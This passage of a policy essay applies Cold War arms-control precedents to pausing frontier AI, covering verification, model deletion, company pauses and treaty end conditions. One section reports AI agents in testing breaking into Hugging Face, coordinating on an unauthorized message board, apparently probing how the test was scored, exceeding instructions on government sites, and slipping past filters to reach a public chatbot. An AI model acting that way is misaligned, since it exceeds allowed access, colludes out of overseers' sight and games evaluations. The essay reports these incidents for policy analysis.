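In Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspections fail when they reveal too much beyond whether a country is complying. Daley argues that AI could make this problem worse, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from records that look harmless.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's chips regularly reported only that total use had stayed under the limit. A long series of these reports might still show how often the laboratory ran experiments, and interruptions might show how reliable its equipment was. An American analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and published research to estimate when the next model would be ready, or how quickly China could mobilize its chips in a crisis. The laboratory would also have to consider what a better AI system could infer from today's records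 in five years.

The laboratory might then insist on providing less data. That would make the Americans less sure that it was complying, so they would use more powerful analysis or ask for more access, and either would make the laboratory more nervous. Daley concludes that a "technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

Opponents of an agreement could exploit the remaining doubt. Daley's example is hiding a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. The method was real, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock and a way to build the cavity undetected. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters stressed the difficulties. Better science could narrow the range of possibilities, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

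Daley shows that this cycle could happen but doesn't show that it must. Better analysis also lets a monitor learn more about compliance from the same data, so the monitor might need less data. An agreement could become easier or harder depending on which effect was larger, and nobody has measured either at the scale of a treaty. The danger is probably greatest when the monitor receives continuous records and smallest when it receives an occasional yes or no.

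Daley proposes designing systems that transmit whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected country check what they collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody knows whether the methods would hold up against a national intelligence service. He wants governments, companies and scientists to begin joint tests before countries commit to treaty positions. The scientists who did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

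### Destroying a missile and deleting a model

A missile was gone once inspectors had watched a crew crush or burn it. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a copy works as well as the original. Deleting the weights in front of an inspector would not prove that no copies existed elsewhere. A zero option for existing models is therefore impossible to verify, which is the strongest objection to using the INF Treaty as a template. Daley also writes that monitors have "information, not a warning" if they find a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

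But the missile cuts under the INF Treaty could be reversed. Both countries could keep the warheads, and their engineers still knew how to build the missiles. They gave up equipment that would have taken time and money to replace. The closest equivalent in AI is hardware. A thief with a copy of a leading model still needs many advanced chips to run it on a large scale, and inspectors can watch a crew dismantle a data center. An AI agreement would probably have to accept existing models and limit future training, much as the test ban left existing bombs alone.

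### Private builders and reluctant governments

NATO's governments controlled their missiles, so they could promise to withhold them. Private companies build frontier AI, and Fujimoto and Benz worry that companies competing for first place may give too little weight to national interests.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI paused again in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). A private company was slowing the American arming track while the president opposed slowing it. The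 US government did not control the pause, so it could hardly have traded it to China for concessions.

Companies also write their own rules. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reached the company's highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. European Union law requires leading AI companies to have such a policy, but OpenAI's promise is voluntary. Read literally, the promise would also let the company resume development once it had specified the safeguards, before putting them in place.

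Governments can overcome this difference by passing laws, and some AI company employees want governments to act. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI has since promised to promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Vaynman and Volpe write that companies have joined restrictive arrangements before, when membership gave them access to profitable markets or help with the costs.

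State ownership did not guarantee control, since the Soviet state owned its arms industry and still had trouble restraining it. Private ownership matters most when a government does not want to restrain its companies, and so far the American government has not wanted to.

### When the arming track endangers its owner

A missile could not leave its base and look for a target on its own, although storing one still carried risks. In January 1985, a fire in the motor of a Pershing II killed three American soldiers at a base near Heilbronn, in West Germany.

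In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had also gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

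OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as they become more capable. An AI program can therefore harm the country that runs it before anyone deploys a model. In the earlier worked example, arming brought some chance of disaster. With missiles, most of that chance came from how the rival might react, so reassuring the rival could reduce it. With AI, part of the danger would remain even if Beijing felt perfectly safe and did nothing. A threat to race is also less believable with AI, because racing would endanger the country making the threat.

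The danger of frontier AI gives both the United States and China a selfish reason to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend on how companies build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much too short for that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

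If Amodei is right, a country can make its arming track fairly safe on its own. The 2026 incidents count somewhat against his view, because they happened at OpenAI, a leading company that was already monitoring its models. They are not decisive, since OpenAI responded with much stronger controls.

### A lead that might last

During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, which gave both a reason to accept limits. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that artificial general intelligence would remove this reason. If the first country to build it could dominate the world, each country would prefer launching an unsafe system to coming second. Daley argues more cautiously that an exchange of warnings would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they did expect that, the country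 behind would welcome the exchange and the country ahead would refuse it.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be so decisive. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe expected the United States and China to reach major milestones close together, and each to be unsure how long any lead would last. The seven-month gap fits this so far. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not test a disarming strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to win everything might still attack.

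The Lowy Institute's argument also assumes that the rival will keep going whatever happens. In that case a country that stops gives up the prize and still faces the danger. If each could see that the other had stopped, both would do better to stop, provided they feared disaster more than they wanted to win. A winner-takes-all race therefore makes monitoring harder to agree on but also more valuable.

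### Staying ready to resume training

A government that agreed to stop training larger AI models might want equivalents of the four safeguards that accompanied the 1963 test ban:

- **Permitted research:** Companies would continue with smaller training runs, safety research and tests of existing models.
- **Staff:** They would keep the engineers who know how to run the largest training jobs, whose skills might otherwise go elsewhere.
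- **Chips:** They would keep enough chips connected in large clusters to restart quickly.
- **Monitoring:** The government would improve its ability to detect secret training in other countries.

Readiness would be much easier to maintain than it was for nuclear tests. Rocket launchers on Johnston Island were useless while the test ban held, but companies can use AI chips during a pause to run existing models for paying customers.

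A company's ability to train powerful models would also improve during the pause, which is the harder problem. Finke notes that a limit on computing power does not stop AI progress, because algorithms and data keep getting better. Suppose, for illustration, that each year better algorithms triple what a company can get from the same chips. After a two-year pause, its first full-sized training run would be equivalent to one nine times as large before the pause, or 18 times as large if it had also doubled its chips. Resuming at full scale would be both fast and dangerous, because the company would skip the intermediate models it would have built without the pause and could not learn from their problems.

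AI now does some of this research itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. A ban on research into algorithms would be hard to enforce, because much of that research needs few chips. It could also drive away people a company needs to make its models safer. A government could instead lower the computing limit as algorithms improved. In the example, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the largest permitted models at the same level. When the pause ended, the government could raise the limit in small steps, as Finke proposes.

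Readiness is also supposed to discourage cheating. If one country secretly resumed training, its head start would be the time the other country took to notice plus the time that country took to restart its own training. If noticing took three months and restarting took two weeks, keeping chips on permanent standby could shorten the head start by at most two weeks, while better monitoring could shorten it by far more.

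### When a pause should end

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and on the environment, and found that none set precise criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave before the agreement's purpose was achieved. An AI agreement would need better criteria for when it ends, because most proposals for one treat the limits as temporary.

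A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also spend the final months preparing to expand. Finke considers ending the limit after a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Accident-free use of today's models would also be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Progress in safety research is more closely related to the risk, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

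Finke therefore recommends an agreement lasting five years, during which a new organization would draw up conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on how long the fastest-built data center took to build, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The agreement is weakest in its fifth year, because a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

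### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried shorter pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer but continued with smaller ones, and it gave safety research priority when moving work to more secure systems. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

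On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The company said it would resume after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and run more tests in which people tried to break through its defenses (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

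The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described the company running its frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI had shown that a company could stop its most advanced work and restart it in less than two weeks. The condition for restarting was fairly clear because a specific fault had caused the pause. A government that paused AI because nobody knew how to control the next generation of models would have no single fault to fix. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met the condition, which Beijing would not accept as verification.

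Anthropic delayed its next model for a different purpose, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model's estimate and Amodei can both be right, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when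 somebody builds dangerous AI. The estimate also covers only lost time, not whatever Anthropic gains from better security.

Anthropic's second commitment may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, but it remains small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's similar estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm this one.

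Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small, like slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. As with the test ban, how much a pause slows companies depends largely on what work they are still allowed to do.

### The 1979 decision rewritten for AI

One way to test the precedent is to write an AI version of each part of NATO's decision and see which details a government could not fill in.

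| Part | NATO in 1979 | Frontier AI | Can Washington fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Soviet SS-20s | Chinese models about seven months behind, and loss of control over any country's models | Partly |
| Program | 572 missiles in five countries | A set of very large American training runs | Partly |
| Deadline | Late 1983, when the first missiles would be ready | The date when those runs may begin | No |
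| Offer | Equal, verified ceilings on land-based missiles | Both countries declare and monitor all runs above an agreed size | Partly |
| Gesture | Withdrawal of 1,000 old warheads | Publication of some American safety research | Yes |

The full decision might read: "The United States will allow its companies to begin training runs above a set size on a given date. Until then, it will negotiate with China on declaring and monitoring all such runs. It may delay or reduce its own companies' runs in the light of concrete results."

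The threat is only partly clear because it includes American models, which might act on their own. NATO did not have that worry about its Pershing II missiles. Washington could describe the program, but the companies would own it and might change their plans. Washington could also draft an offer along the lines of Daley's proposal, although officials would still have to choose the size of training run to cover and find a way to check it that neither country regarded as spying. The gesture is easy because Washington would give up little, as NATO did when it withdrew old warheads, but for the same reason Beijing would learn little from it about American intentions.

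AI policy mainly lacks an equivalent of NATO's deadline for negotiations. Unlike NATO's missiles, a large training run can start as soon as a company has the chips, so a government would need legal power to make companies wait. Amodei has proposed a law that would let the US government block training that presents an unacceptable risk. Extending that law to let the government delay training during negotiations would make a deadline possible.

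Lifland would reverse NATO's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The date for resuming would serve as the missing deadline, and the pause would be a far greater sacrifice than anything NATO offered in 1979. But with a lead of about seven months, the United States would have to set that date before it knew whether the talks were making progress.
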